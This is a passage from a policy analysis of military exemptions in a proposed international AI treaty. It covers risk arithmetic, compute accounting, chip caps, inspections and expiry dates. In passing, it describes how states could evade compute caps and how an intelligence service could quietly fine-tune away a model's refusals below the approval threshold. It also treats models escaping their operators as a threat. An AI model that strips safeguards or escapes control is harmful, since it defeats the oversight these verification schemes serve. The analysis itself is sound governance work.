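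Suppose that civilian programmes carry a 60 per cent chance of disaster and military ones 50 per cent, for a total of 80 per cent. Rules that cut only the civilian risk by 80 per cent would leave a total of 56 per cent, while rules that cut both risks by 80 per cent would leave 21 per cent. The exemption therefore achieves about 41 per cent of the risk reduction that full coverage would, whereas the simple formula gives 55 per cent. Making civilian AI safer helps less when military AI is likely to cause a disaster anyway. An exemption therefore looks worse to people who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous than to people who think the danger is real but small.

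### What a partial exemption has to achieve

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that monitoring can vary greatly in how intrusive and how effective it is, and they count persuading states to participate among the main difficulties for any international body that sets AI standards. A partial exemption is meant to drop the checks that governments dislike most and keep those that reduce the most risk. In Case A, a partial exemption that left 80 per cent of the risk under the rules would beat the full exemption if the powers had more than a 35 per cent chance of joining, compared with 50 per cent for the full exemption. In Case B, it would beat full coverage if that chance exceeded 25 per cent.

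| Option | What the armed forces accept | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cover training, exempt use | Limits and checks on their training runs | Any say over what they do with finished models |
| Keep duties, drop inspection | Safety rules and a duty to report incidents | The power to check for itself |
| Cap the exempt computing power | A count of their chips and a limit on how many are exempt | Knowledge of what happens below the cap |
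| Set an expiry date | The possible loss of the exemption | Authority until that date |

### Covering training but exempting use

Under a partial exemption, the agency would treat a military training run like any other but would have no authority over how the armed forces used the finished model. The closest published design is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Its training limits bind governments' own runs, but it leaves everyone, including soldiers, largely free to run existing models. It focuses on training partly because inspectors can more easily check whether someone is creating a new model than whether they are using an old one dangerously. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, similarly confines training to audited clusters during a pause agreed by the United States and China.

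Inspectors could use the fact that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but not train large ones. Another method is compute accounting, in which special processors attached to the chips would record each job in a form that hides its content. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if the recorded jobs account for the data centre's full computing capacity, and none contributed to a large training run, the operator has proved that no such run took place. An air force could in principle show that it had trained nothing above the limit without revealing what it had asked its models.

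Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a state would have to compromise many chips to get round limits on development but only a few to break rules on use. They suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the factory, that sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

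Most of this equipment is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms best suited to checking a treaty mostly still need research, while those available now are of limited use for that purpose. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that chip security able to withstand a capable state is two to five years away. Until then, their design would require American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the facility and to approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP, after a chance to examine all the training code and data. The inspectors could not take storage devices away, but a Chinese official could still read the US Navy's code and data. Generals might find this almost as hard to accept as full coverage, so the option might not make joining much more likely.

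The option would also leave the agency without authority over a military model that escaped its operators after training. The boundary between training and use is also unclear. Under the draft's definitions, fine-tuning counts as training, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so an intelligence service could strip out a model's refusals without telling anyone. A model can also become more capable without any training, through better instructions or more computation for each answer. And if a finished model can do AI research, using it is also a way to develop the next one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement becomes less reliable as models improve.

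Shared facilities cause a practical problem for military exemptions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes how armed forces increasingly rely on public cloud services, foundation models and research staff. If an army runs its exempt work in a company's data centre, inspectors looking for forbidden training there will be working close to military secrets.

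### Keeping the duties and dropping inspection

Under a partial exemption, armed forces would have to follow the agency's safety rules and report escapes and thefts, but no foreign official could visit them. These duties would be more specific than the "due regard" that governments must show for the safety of civil aircraft. No published design appears to combine binding safety duties with a complete ban on military inspections. Scher and colleagues come closest, proposing more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They would still require proof that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work, and they acknowledge that the special treatment could harm the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

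The rules for suspected secret sites protect the two most important states, the United States and China, even more. Although this is one of the strictest published designs, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either state could veto a visit to its own bases. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue.

Without inspectors, the agency would depend on people who know what is happening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people rather than equipment: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. These need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of speaking out each year, a project with 300 staff has a 78 per cent chance of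 at least one leak that year, while a project with 30 has a 14 per cent chance. A large forbidden training programme would therefore be hard to keep secret for long, but a few officers could much more easily hide a decision not to report an escaped agent.

Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These protections would help a company engineer more than an air force officer, because the government that had to protect the officer could also prosecute him for revealing military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying informants might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

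The main weakness is that an honest state and a dishonest one could send the agency identical reports. Americans who already expect China to cheat would see the duties as a limit on the United States alone. The option would also do little to stop companies from moving work into military programmes, since nobody could check what they did there. It would be most useful after an accident, because a government that had failed to report an escape would have broken a treaty.

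### Capping the exempt computing power

Negotiators could instead exempt a fixed amount of military computing power and apply the agency's rules to everything above it. Scher and colleagues propose a small allowance that isn't specific to militaries, letting anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Fujimoto and Benz propose nearly the reverse of an exemption, limiting computing power only for military AI. They argue that limiting all frontier models is contentious because it affects innovation, privacy and competitiveness, and that limiting one field may be more workable.

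Their proposal rests on the hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely in military applications than in AI generally. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue against this in *The LLM Mirage*. They write that an adversary with the right data and widely available hardware can build weapons from specialised models, so limits on computing power only restrict expensive systems. They are probably right about a drone that recognises tanks. Computing power is a better guide, though still an imperfect one, for an agency concerned with general-purpose models that might escape.

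The size of the cap depends on how often members review it. About 8,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a cap meant to prevent a run of that size would have to be below 8,000 even with annual reviews. With reviews only every three years, it would have to be about 2,700, because the armed forces could spend all three years on a single run. The cap would also have to shrink as algorithms improved.

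A cap helps inspectors by limiting how many missing chips a government can attribute to military use. If a government said that its air force had borrowed 30,000 missing chips, a cap of 5,000 would leave at least 25,000 unexplained. It is harder to check what the exempt chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because electricity readings reveal little about AI if other power-hungry machines share the building. This could be difficult for weapons laboratories, which run nuclear simulations on chips that can also train AI. Compute accounting might help them, because the operator could show that a set of chips had run only simulations in a given month.

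Allies could defeat the cap by pooling their allowances. Five states with 2,700 exempt chips each could put all 13,500 in one data centre and pass 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. The treaty would therefore have to require joint projects to share a single allowance. Armies could also avoid the cap by renting, since an army that uses a commercial cloud may own no chips. Fine-tuning would mostly escape the cap as well, because eight H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP of further training on a bought or stolen model in a year.

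Political pressure might undo the cap even if the technical rules held. Gupta and Reddie warn that governments can easily renegotiate computing thresholds as domestic priorities shift, because nobody has settled what counts as turning AI into a weapon. A defence ministry that ran short of chips could simply ask for more, and the agency would struggle to prove that another thousand chips were dangerous.

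### Setting an expiry date

An exemption could also end after a fixed period unless members renewed it. No published proposal applies this to military AI, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends it for a whole agreement, which would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference every three years but no expiry.

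The expiry date is the easiest of these terms to verify, because any state can tell when it has passed. Whether the exemption then continues or lapses by default matters more than the date. If ending the exemption requires unanimous agreement, a single state that benefits can keep it indefinitely, whereas if renewing it requires unanimous agreement, a single opponent can end it. If the agency decides by consensus, the treaty would have to make lapsing the default from the start.

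The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they did so indefinitely. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their privileges. The states without nuclear weapons could have used the deadline to demand more, but they also needed the treaty. Members of an AI agency might face the same choice after five years, if ending the exemption meant losing the United States or China.

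A fixed expiry date also lets people prepare for it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that developers who expect limits to end will get ready to expand, and that interest groups will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. If a military exemption had an expiry date, the armed forces would have a reason to train as many models as possible before then. Ending the exemption would stop new training runs, but the armed forces would still have the models they had already trained, and an agency with authority only over training could do nothing about them.

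A state that lost its exemption could also leave, since the same proposal would let members withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, which would give the other members time to react if an outsider started to build. But a state whose armed forces had accumulated chips during a five-year exemption would already have its data centres, so the other members would have much less warning.

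Five years may also be too long. In Gan's example a pause lasts less than 19 months, or less than 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both are shorter than the five-year term and the three years between Scher and colleagues' reviews. But the best argument for a temporary exemption is that inspection technology needs time. If compute accounting works in two to five years, the agency could check military training without sending officials into the building, and governments would have much less reason to refuse. Members could therefore end the exemption when the equipment passes agreed tests, or on a fixed date at the latest, so that a defence ministry couldn't keep its exemption by making sure the equipment never passed.
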